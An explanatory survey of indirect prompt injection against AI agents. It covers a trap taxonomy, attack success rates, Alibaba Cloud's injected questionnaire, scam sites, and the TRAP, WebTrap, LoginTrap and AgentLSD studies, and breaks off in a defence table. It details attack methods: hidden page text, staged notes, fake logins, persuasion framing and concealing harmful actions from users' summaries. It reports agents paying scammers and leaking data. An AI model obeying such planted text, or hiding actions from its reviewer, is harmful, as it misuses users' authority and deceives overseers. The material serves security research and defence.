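# Traps for AI agents: hijacked actions, chain reactions among agents, and misled human reviewers

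## How text on a web page can direct an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading content and calling tools to carry out a task for a user. Agents answer email, write software, fill in web forms and buy things. Much of what they read comes from strangers, and a model has no fully reliable way to tell the user's instructions from those written into a page, an email or a file by someone else. An agent trap is content that someone places in a web page or other digital resource to misdirect or exploit an agent that reads it.

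In a hypothetical case, a traveller gives an agent access to her email and a payment card and asks it to compare prices at three hotels in Lisbon. The first hotel's page lists its rates, but it also contains a request for AI agents to forward the guest's booking emails to an outside address and pay a deposit immediately, neither of which the traveller asked for.

### The agent loop

Every agent runs some version of the same cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will process. For the traveller's agent, the prompt would contain the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool (a browser, her email account, a payment service) and her request. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call,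 which is a request for the software to perform an action. Here, the model would first call the browser to open the first hotel's page. The software opens the page and adds its text to the end of the prompt. The model then processes the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model answers the user without calling another tool.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The passage on the first hotel's page therefore stays in the model's input while the agent looks up the second and third hotels, at least until the conversation grows so long that the software replaces it with a summary. Bolin points out that a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each takes effect as it runs. An email that the agent sends at the fourth step has therefore left the account before the traveller reads any of the answer.

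### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers label the parts of a prompt by role. Bolin lists the roles in Codex's initial prompt, from highest priority to lowest, as system, developer, user and assistant. Agents commonly add a label for tool output, which includes web pages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended rule that the model should use this text but never obey it. But the model receives the whole prompt, including the markers that show where each role starts and stops, as one continuous sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words).

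Ye and colleagues tested how much those markers matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Under the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text, so the probe's result depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the label. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion of roles to 70% where they measured the most.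 This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if a command on a web page works by sounding like a user.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which keep the contents of the field separate from the commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this separation isn't possible in a language model, because the model only ever predicts the next token from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

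The traveller might look at the hotel's page herself and notice nothing. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council page about bin collections and put six instructions to AI assistants in it. Four reached the model as ordinary page text: a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, a one-pixel element, and a note in plain view. The software that extracted the text ignored the styling, so it kept words that no person would see. It dropped the other two, an HTML comment and an image's alternative text, but a tool that passes on the raw HTML would have kept them. A human visitor saw a subscription price of £52, but the model also received a request, a few lines further down, to describe the subscription as free.

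For an attack to work, a model must follow the attacker's text as well as read it, and models do not follow everything they read. However, they can follow text even after flagging it as odd. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, asked Claude and Codex for worked answers to an algebra quiz whose file contained an extra problem, invisible on the printed page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The problem was harmless, and the assistants might have been more likely to resist a more alarming addition, but whoever wrote the document had still enlarged the task without the user's knowledge.

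### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

This technique is generally called indirect prompt injection. Someone other than the user places instructions, sometimes hidden, in material that a model reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text asking the recruiter's screening model to approve it. When the instructions cause an agent to take a harmful action, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term agent hijacking. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that evaluates AI models.

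*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which already used the phrase "agent traps", breaks the attack into steps. An attacker first poisons a source such as a public page or a shared database. An agent then retrieves the poisoned text, and the model processes it as trustworthy information and, because it tends to follow instructions, does what the text says. The attacker doesn't need to own the page. A guest who can post a review on the Lisbon hotel's page has enough access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes, in which attackers controlled places such as reviews, adverts, code comments and incoming emails.

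The agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that another party tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy described the problem in 1988. The hotel cannot read the traveller's email or charge her card, but her agent can. If the attack works, the email service and the bank receive valid requests from software she authorised, so neither has an obvious reason to refuse.

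Developers can fix the bug in an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage instead. He passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, the traveller's agent could read the hotel's page, but it could not send mail on her behalf or spend her money while that page was in its input. It also could not book the room, which she may well ask it to do next.

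### A classification of traps

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues posted on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026, sorts these attacks by the part of the system they target. The six classes are content injection traps (what the agent perceives), semantic manipulation traps (how it reasons), cognitive state traps (its memory and learning), behavioural control traps (its actions), systemic traps (the dynamics among many agents) and human-in-the-loop traps (the person who supervises it). The paper acknowledges that the classes overlap. For example, a hidden passage that makes an agent pay a deposit is a content injection trap because of where it is hidden and a behavioural control trap because of its effect. The table sets out the last three classes.

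| Class | Sub-type | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural control | Embedded jailbreak sequences | Places text in an outside resource that overrides the model's safety training when the agent reads it |
| | Data exfiltration traps | Induces the agent to find private data and send it to the attacker |
| | Sub-agent spawning traps | Induces an orchestrator, an agent that hands parts of a task to other agents, to start sub-agents that serve the attacker |
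| Systemic | Congestion traps | Broadcasts a signal that sends many similar agents after one limited resource at the same time |
| | Interdependence cascades | Disturbs a fragile balance, so that agents reacting to one another amplify the disturbance |
| | Tacit collusion | Plants a shared signal by which agents coordinate, for example on high prices, without communicating |
| | Compositional fragment traps | Splits a harmful instruction into innocent-looking pieces that take effect once several agents combine them |
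| | Sybil attacks | Runs many false agent identities to sway a group's decision |
| Human-in-the-loop | None named | Uses the agent's output to tire the reviewer, to present a harmful action in a benign technical summary, or to pass on a malicious link |

The evidence for these types of trap is uneven. Franklin and colleagues call behavioural control traps better understood and cite cases such as the single email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. They describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as "more theoretical" and expect them to emerge as agent economies grow. Franklin made a stronger claim in an X post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*: "Every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks." The paper itself offers less evidence than that, so its cautious wording is the better guide. It calls compositional fragment traps "more hypothetical",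 and for human-in-the-loop traps it offers one incident report, about summarisation tools that repeated hidden ransomware commands to users as repair steps, and an argument by other researchers that injected prompts could plant phishing links.

### From the page to the person who approves

All three classes of trap can occur in one task. The passage on the hotel's page steers the traveller's agent. If that agent is an orchestrator and leaves payment to a sub-agent, its hand-over message may include the hotel's request, which the sub-agent then receives from inside the system rather than from a web page. A false notice that two rooms remain could also lead hundreds of other travellers' agents to book at once, much as automated traders amplified one another's selling in the 2010 Flash Crash. Finally, the traveller receives a summary with an approval prompt, a message asking her to allow or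 deny an action before it runs. Most of what she knows about the hotel as the reviewer comes from the agent that read the trap.

That summary may leave out the attack. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues required attackers both to cause a harmful action and to keep any sign of it out of the agent's final response, which is what users tend to read. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A planted marketing email makes it mark a contract deadline as read, and its summary looks normal but omits the deadline. Most products keep a record of tool calls, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

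Franklin and colleagues name two human weaknesses that an attacker could exploit at this point. Approval fatigue means that a reviewer pays less attention after answering many approval prompts. For example, after allowing thirty page visits and calendar look-ups, the traveller allows the deposit without reading the amount. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it does not flag. This can happen on the first prompt, if she books the hotel that the agent ranks cheapest or doesn't ask about her emails because the summary leaves them out. Showing fewer prompts would reduce approval fatigue, but it would not help a reviewer who trusts a well-written but false summary.

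### Attack success rates and their limits

The usual measure in tests of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In the Gray Swan competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the overall rate rises to 12.8% if only the 67,634 submissions are counted.

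Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate the same underlying quantity, and each must measure it validly. Rates from different tests often fail the first condition because the attacks differ. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had been the weakest model in the competition, but two others did worse in the rerun. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which testers had developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time.

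The number of attempts matters as much. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Real attempts don't follow the formula as neatly. When CAISI repeated five attack tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have reached nearly 100% if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, but some tasks were much harder than others. VentureBeat reports a similar rise, citing a February 2026 system card for an agent that works through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200.

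There is no standard definition of a successful attack. About 16% of the attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but only around half of those also met the concealment criteria for the agent's final response, so a test that ignored concealment would have reported nearly double the 8.5% success rate. The judge that scores the attempts also makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues show that two systems that both fail half the time can have measured failure rates of 46% and 60%, even if the judge is right 80% of the time on each, because it misses more failures than it falsely reports in one system and does the reverse in the other.

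Newer models resist these attacks far better, but their scores need the same careful reading. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, while in Gray Swan's more general test attackers reached 2.0% after 15 attempts. Both figures describe one model and don't predict the traveller's risk. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their own rates as measures of security in real use, because their attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages few real attackers have. They also note that a low rate still matters for agents that process thousands of outside texts a day. An average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a theft of files, so CAISI recommends reporting the rate for each task separately.

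## Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting AI agents

Indirect prompt injections can come from companies as well as criminals. On 1 December 2026, a developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud had answered his queries with instructions for his AI agent to provide details of his computer and of its own orders. The company acknowledged the practice the next day and described it as a defence against abuse.

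### What the company asked for

The agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, a program for managing rented servers with typed commands, to look up storage, virtual machines, databases and bills. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the queries worked for about an hour. Then calls to several services began to fail. Error messages can carry injections, as web pages can, and some of the failed calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

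The message's sender claimed to be an "analysis proxy" that needed an "attestation" from the client. It told the agent to resend its request with the computer's login name, the email address on the developer's code commits, the developer's public IP address, and the region and instance of any cloud machine involved. The agent was also supposed to give the code repository's address and to name itself and its model, which meant reading environment variables and configuration files. The sender also wanted the agent's task, rules and list of tools, which *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) equates with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an agent. An agent that complied would get a token to unlock its later requests, and one that refused would get an error code.

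ZengLeiPro noted that his queries needed none of this information, and he sent none of it. To check where the message came from, he repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, which was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. His Mac held no extra certificate that would have let someone alter the traffic in transit. The message appeared only when a request contained the exact string the tool uses to identify itself. With small changes to the string, he got ordinary errors again. These checks came from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company's statement leaves little doubt that the message came from Alibaba Cloud.

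### The company's explanation

Alibaba Cloud's customer service posted that statement on Weibo on 2 December. The company blamed high-frequency calls through an AI agent, which had triggered a risk-control policy that blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the task's running environment. It said the purpose was to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the data only for security. It promised to use such measures in future only with conclusive evidence of malicious use. It also promised, in The Hacker News' translation, that "countermeasure information will no longer be returned as prompts". As of 7 December, Cornelißen had found no security advisory and no confirmation that the change was in place.

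The rate of requests can't fully explain the message, because a single request with the tool's identifying string was enough to bring it back, even without an access key. The Hacker News suggests that the earlier hour of heavy use may have left some trace tied to the developer's setup, but nobody has established this.

Alibaba Cloud's documentation presents the tool as suitable for AI agents because its commands are text-based and predictable. Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a setting that marks each request as coming from an agent, so the company's services can tell agent calls from manual ones, but an abuser could leave it off. The strongest argument for the hidden questionnaire is that an abusive agent running unattended might answer it truthfully and expose its operator. But an abuser who noticed the message could ignore it or lie, while an honest customer's agent might hand over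 real data without the customer knowing.

It is also uncertain who wrote the message. Cornelißen reports that James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published the same text about 40 minutes before the failures began. Kettle's AI testing tool had received it from a target in a private bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. Nobody has confirmed a link between the two cases. If both companies had bought the same anti-bot product, its supplier would share responsibility for the wording, but this is only a guess.

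### The criminal version

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the security company Zscaler's July 2026 account of two live campaigns in which attackers tried to make money by giving agents similar instructions. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them. They hid the instructions from people either by moving text off the visible page or by placing it in JSON-LD, structured data that describes a page to machines.

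One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told agents working on coding tasks that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and guided them through a cryptocurrency payment for a bogus key. The scam also targeted human developers. The other site used a lookalike address to impersonate DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first.

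Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. No model did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

| | Alibaba Cloud | Fake Python documentation | Fake DeBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Known company on its own domain | Unnamed attackers | Unnamed attackers |
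| Aim | To detect abuse, by its own account | To sell a worthless key | To pass as the real service |
| Target | Agents using its command-line tool | Coding agents and human developers | Agents searching for or ranking the service |
| Agents that complied | None known | 4 of 26 models, in Zscaler's own test | 2 models, in Zscaler's own test |
| Losses | None known | None reported | None reported |

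### Traps found and losses shown

The motives differ sharply, but in all three columns someone placed real instructions where real agents would read them, and nobody showed that a victim lost money or data. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any answers. The four payments show what some models would do, but the researchers' own agent made them.

Wider surveys of the web also find plenty of text written for agents but few serious attacks. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security vendor Signals Corps, covers the headers of 217 million page responses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Headers are lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not show. Andrews found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, and most of these headers pointed to another resource. Thirty sites sent injection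 attempts, of which 22 were pranks. The few that asked for real actions could work only on an agent able to carry them out, such as one with access to a database.

These counts probably miss some of the worst cases, because a server can show a trap to agents and hide it from everyone else. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration in which a page displayed its trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. The page led the agent through a directory of links letter by letter, so that the addresses it opened spelled out private details. The researchers obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages. An archive crawler would have missed both that trap and Alibaba Cloud's message, because neither would have been shown to it. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had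 classified the visitor as an AI bot, so some servers already distinguish AI bots from other visitors.

An Ars Technica report, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), found that documentation files on more than 100 websites referred to potentially dangerous code, which many visiting agents installed automatically. This is stronger evidence that agents outside a laboratory act on what they read on websites than Zscaler's discovery of two live sites, which does not establish that any agents complied. The report does not establish that a theft occurred.

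### Who answers for a hijacked agent

Franklin and colleagues distinguish content that an agent merely misreads from content that someone builds to take control of the agent. An agent that mistakes a hotel's crossed-out price for the current one has misread a page that nobody designed to deceive it. The fake documentation and Alibaba Cloud's message clearly belong to the second category. Alibaba Cloud's message gave the agent orders that the user had not given, and it could gather data only if agents obeyed.

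The company's motive doesn't change this, though it may well matter to a court deciding on a penalty. A rule based on how the content works would cover the cloud provider, the scammers and the pranksters, while a rule based on intent to steal would cover only the scammers. The first rule is more useful to the agent, which can see that a message contains orders but can't check why someone sent them.

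The paper uses "Accountability Gap" for the unsettled question of whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the site's owner is liable when a hijacked agent does damage. ZengLeiPro had given his agent access to his files, and Alibaba Cloud had sent it orders. If the agent had complied, the model provider would have supplied a model that followed a stranger's orders. Alibaba Cloud would seem the obvious party to hold responsible, because it is identifiable and has admitted sending the prompt. Noticing the leak would have been harder than deciding who was responsible, because if the promised token had worked, ZengLeiPro's queries would have succeeded again and he might have had no reason to look for a leak.

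In the criminal cases the site owner may be impossible to find, so the loss falls to the operator, the provider and the user to divide. Zscaler's test gives some support to a claim against providers, since 22 of the 26 models did not pay and a buyer might reasonably expect the same of the other four. Andrews's own experiments suggest that operators may be liable. Three Claude models found her test headers and ignored them by default, but acted on them in seven of nine runs when the prompt asked them to do as the site directed. An operator who writes such a prompt gives some of the user's authority to whoever runs the site.

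### Declared content for AI readers

Franklin and colleagues propose several web-wide measures, including standards for declaring which of a site's content is meant for AI readers. The nearest existing equivalent is llms.txt, a file that describes a site to language models. In November 2026, 11.29% of the 10,000 most popular websites published one, according to AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026). Few agents seem to read them. *97% Of LLMS.txt Files Got No Requests, Ahrefs Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI retrieval bots made only 1% of the requests for such files across 137,000 domains.

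Files that websites openly publish for AI agents can also contain traps. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 files. Half of them follow the specified structure, and a few contain prompt injections. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes an attack through an llms.txt file.

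Declarations would be most useful against outsiders. If an agent took guidance only from a hotel's declared file, a guest couldn't give it orders by planting them in a review, because guests can't edit that file. But Alibaba Cloud and the scammers each controlled the server, so they could have declared any text they liked to be for agents. Such a declaration identifies the intended reader but gives no reason to obey the text. Alibaba Cloud had in effect made one already by addressing its message openly to the client, and the scammers had put some of their text in JSON-LD, a format for telling machines what a page contains.

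Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to disclose their identity would make it easier to serve them tailored attacks. Alibaba Cloud's message depended on one exact identifying string, which shows that a single string can be enough for a server to tailor content to an agent.

### Reputation scores and source filters

A reputation score for domains would work better against the scammers. A newly registered imitation of DeBank should score badly, and Zscaler's result when models had the genuine site for comparison suggests that a trusted reference helps them a great deal. The score would have to be based on something harder to manipulate than search rankings, because both campaigns had raised their sites' rankings. It would also have to avoid marking down every legitimate new software library for having a new website.

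If anything, the same score would have done harm in the Alibaba Cloud case. The domain was genuine, the certificate was valid and the developer had chosen to deal with the company, so a high score would have given the agent one more reason to comply. Lowering the domain's score after the incident would create a different problem, because a customer whose servers run on Alibaba Cloud cannot simply stop contacting it.

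A source filter, which decides what an agent may read before the text reaches the model, has much the same strengths and weaknesses. A strict list of approved sites would have kept out both of the fake ones, but it would also have blocked some legitimate documentation that a coding agent needs. Any list that allowed the developer's queries would have let Alibaba Cloud's reply through. A filter that approved outgoing traffic by whole domain would also have missed the leak because, as Cornelißen points out, the return address was on the company's own domain.

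Cornelißen proposes instead that the software around the model check each action against the user's task. The agent could then read local files or send data out only when the task called for it, not just because a tool's output contained an instruction to do so. If the user asked for a list of databases, the agent would have no reason to open a settings file or report its own instructions, even if a respectable company asked it to. Cornelißen doubts that labeling tool output as untrusted would be enough. ARTEX, a security-testing framework, did this, and its model still carried out an injected command.

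## The TRAP benchmark and what diverts a browser agent

Whether an agent follows instructions in a stranger's text depends partly on how the text is written and where the agent finds it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied both in tests of browser agents, which use a language model to operate a web browser for someone.

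### Six copied websites

The December 2025 experiment used working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The researchers wrote three ordinary tasks for each site, such as reading out the details of a calendar event or checking a job candidate's profile. They planted text in places where outsiders can often write, including posts, profiles and an event's location field.

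Each text was designed to get the agent to click a button or a link. It combined one of seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion with one of five techniques known to work on language models. The principles include authority (a notice supposedly from an administrator) and social proof (a claim that everyone else has already done this). The techniques range from a blunt command to ignore earlier instructions to a planted series of reasoning steps for the model to continue. Each of the 35 resulting texts was paired with all 18 tasks, and six models attempted all 630 combinations.

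The researchers counted a diversion when the agent clicked the planted button or link, which opened a pornographic site that no task required. A click alone doesn't show that the agent would have leaked anything, but it would let an attacker control everything the agent read next. Korgul and colleagues cite a demonstration against ChatGPT Operator, a commercial browser agent, in which text in a GitHub issue sent the agent to a page that collected private data.

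The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%.

| Model | Tasks completed with no attack present | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were the best at the ordinary tasks and also clicked fairly rarely. The researchers take this as a sign that staying on task and resisting attacks go together. LLaMA had a low attack success rate too, but it finished barely a fifth of the ordinary tasks, so it may have escaped some traps only because it got lost. The attack success rate also leaves out 639 runs in which an agent met the planted text and then used up its 35 steps without helping the attacker or finishing the user's task.

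Attacks that fooled GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, while attacks that fooled DeepSeek-R1 worked on the others 39.1% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model will visit a page therefore has good reason to develop attacks against the strongest one.

### Buttons, places and a few changed words

The choice between a button and a link had the largest effect. Three models did the same email task with 35 planted texts, once with a button and once with a link. Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked the button in 46% of runs and the link in 6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66% and 9%.

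The experiment doesn't establish why, but one likely reason is that the agents read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that labels every element by its role. A planted button carried the same label as the site's own controls, and an agent has to press controls to complete its task. But many real sites strip buttons out of what users post, so the lower figures for links may be closer to what an ordinary user could achieve.

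The location of the planted text mattered because agents look where the answer is likely to be. On the LinkedIn copy, the user asked which countries a candidate could work in. Text planted in the candidate's "About" section, where people often put that information, diverted three open models 52% of the time, compared with 4% for text in a random post. When the user told the agent to check the "About" section, the rate rose to 59%.

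Korgul and colleagues also tailored some texts to the task, changing no more than a fifth of the wording. For example, they changed a phrase about viewing "this content" to one about viewing the details of the event. The attacks' success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. A text that mentions the event seems more relevant to the user's request. But each condition had only 210 runs, and even the tailored rates were below the overall average of 25%. The effect also varied by model. On the food-delivery task, GPT-5 never clicked either version, and DeepSeek-R1 clicked the tailored one slightly less often.

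The command to ignore earlier instructions succeeded least often of the five techniques. Each technique appeared in 756 runs, so the published counts imply a success rate of 15% for the command and about 30% for planted reasoning steps.

### A detour that ends with the task done

Most real attacks need more than one click, and a user can easily notice when an agent abandons its task. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tried to solve both problems for the attacker by spreading the planted text over three pages.

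Suppose the traveller's agent is looking up a hotel's cancellation policy on a large travel site where members can edit some pages. A note on a page that most visitors pass through recommends a particular route through the site. Further along, a second note says that a separate job must be done first, but does not yet ask for anything dangerous. The last note, beside the entrance to an area the agent doesn't need for its task, describes the harmful job and tells the agent to return to the cancellation policy afterwards. Because the traveller gets her answer, she has little reason to check what else the agent did.

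The researchers built a website and a file directory in which they could set how many steps separated the agent from its answer. Their attacker knew roughly what kind of task the agent would have, but not the exact request, and couldn't change anything once the agent had started. On the longest website tasks, ten steps deep, an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus completed the attacker's goal in 66.7% of cases when the goal involved GitLab and 77.8% when it involved Reddit. A rival attack that used a single page succeeded in 58.3% and 16.7% of cases, even though its attacker knew the user's exact request. The GitLab difference is probably only two tasks, since the percentages suggest a sample of 24.

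The staged attack had a clearer advantage in concealment. Over repeated runs of the long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task 47.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the best of six other attacks. All three notes contributed, since success on the long GitLab tasks fell from 66.7% to 25% when the researchers kept only the last one.

To find out why staging helped, Liu and colleagues gave the agent invented navigation histories, some on the right path and others already in a wrong branch. With longer histories, the agent more often continued in the same direction, whether or not it was right, and more often judged a correct path to be wrong. An agent deep in a long task is therefore inclined to keep going but unsure that it is in the right place, which makes it receptive to a note that explains what to do next.

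The main results come from one open model. With seven other models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 29% of cases or more, which is a much weaker result than completing the goal.

### A login that the task did not need

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disguised their attack as a routine login request. They copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that presented a login as necessary to continue. Its button led to a fake login page. A language model tailored the pop-up's text to each page without being given the user's task. The researchers gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding information or comparing items, along with made-up personal details that they could enter in forms.

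Agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 clicked the fake login in 93% of tasks on average and typed in private details in 86%. Every page worked at least once within nine attempts. When GPT-4o was run in three differently built agent programs, the attack success rate ranged from 68% to 89%.

These rates are far above those in the TRAP experiment, but the tests differ in more than their wording. The LoginTrap attacker controlled the whole page, while the TRAP attacker could change only a small part of someone else's. The 86% is the chance of a leak once an agent has already reached a phishing site, and none of the four models is current.

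Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 filled in the form most consistently after clicking, and Guo and colleagues suggest that being good at finishing a workflow makes this attack worse. In the TRAP results, by contrast, the most capable models were among the hardest to divert. The difference may arise because a login request contains nothing for a careful reader to object to. To spot the trap, the agent would have to check whether the task needs an account or notice that the page's address is wrong.

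### Why the next step works better than an order

An agent's model chooses each action largely by what seems likely to advance the user's task. An order to drop the task conflicts with that aim and also looks like the attacks that developers train their models to refuse. But a statement that the site requires a login, or that a check must be completed first, makes the attacker's action look like a step in the task.

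The agent usually can't check such a statement, because the page is its main source of information about how the site works. An agent that refused all such requests would be of little use, because real sites do require people to log in, accept terms and close pop-ups. Designers of manipulative interfaces exploit much the same habit of complying with routine requests in people. Staging makes the problem harder, because the early notes ask for nothing harmful, and the agent has already followed two instructions from the same source by the time the harmful request arrives.

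This also fits Ye and colleagues' evidence that a model identifies the speaker more by the style of the text than by its label. Liu and colleagues wrote their notes in the style of system instructions or workflow updates and based them on what was already on each page. Without these constraints, attack success on the long GitLab tasks fell from 66.7% to 50%. Blunt orders still work some of the time, so plausible framing makes an attack more likely to succeed but isn't essential.

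### False clues without any orders

A page can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, studied this with 11 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable website to recover a hidden string, the flag. They ran each challenge first without a trap and then with a single trap added. Some traps were instructions, but others were only false evidence, such as the name of an irrelevant file or a misleading example of what a flag looks like. The vulnerability and its solution stayed the same, so they could compare the two versions directly.

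Six models recovered the flag in 41% of the clean runs. Researchers can't measure a trap's effect on an agent that would fail the challenge anyway, so the main comparison covers the five challenges that the models solved most often and the three strongest models that the researchers ran on their own machines. Among runs that still succeeded, a trap typically added about 20 turns and 2,000 tokens of reasoning. In one case, a false error page added 39 turns to a challenge that Gemma-4 31B normally solved in about 10, although the model still found the flag every time.

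The effect on success varied much more between models. Gemma lost almost nothing, while GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its solutions when traps pointed it towards a false goal or a tempting dead end. How often the models visited decoys did not explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited decoys in 57% of its trapped runs, more than either of the others, and solved 87% of those runs, about the same rate as when it avoided them. GPT-OSS visited decoys in 47% of its runs and solved only 28% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. It also spent a median of about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about four for the other two models.

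Golinelli and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on leaving a trap than on avoiding it. That seems right for DeepSeek. For GPT-OSS, poor runs could explain some of the contact with decoys, because an agent that is already doing badly has more time to wander into them. The study has only five runs for each combination of model, challenge and trap, and no control with harmless text of the same length.

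Outside a game, an attacker might forge a log entry that marks a security problem as resolved. An agent investigating the problem could then close the case early, and a defence that looks for instructions would miss the forged entry because it contains none.

### Training, scanners and monitors

Developers have three main ways to defend the model or check its inputs and outputs. One is adversarial training, which changes the model by giving it many examples of planted instructions and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. The trained model processes the user's request and the page together, so it can detect that a request for old emails doesn't belong in a hotel's price list. But it can't use facts that are missing from its input, such as who really owns a site, and it is best prepared for attacks that resemble its training examples.

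A content scanner is usually a separate model that reads incoming text before the agent does and flags or removes suspected attacks. It can catch text that is invisible to a person, because it reads what the agent would read. But a scanner that examines one page at a time cannot detect an attack split across several pages, and an ordinary-looking login request or a false file name gives few signs of an attack. A scanner that is too strict also removes text the agent needs.

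Liu and colleagues measured that drawback on their long GitLab tasks, where they also tried three defences that only add text to the agent's prompt.

| Defence | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 29.2% | 58.3% |
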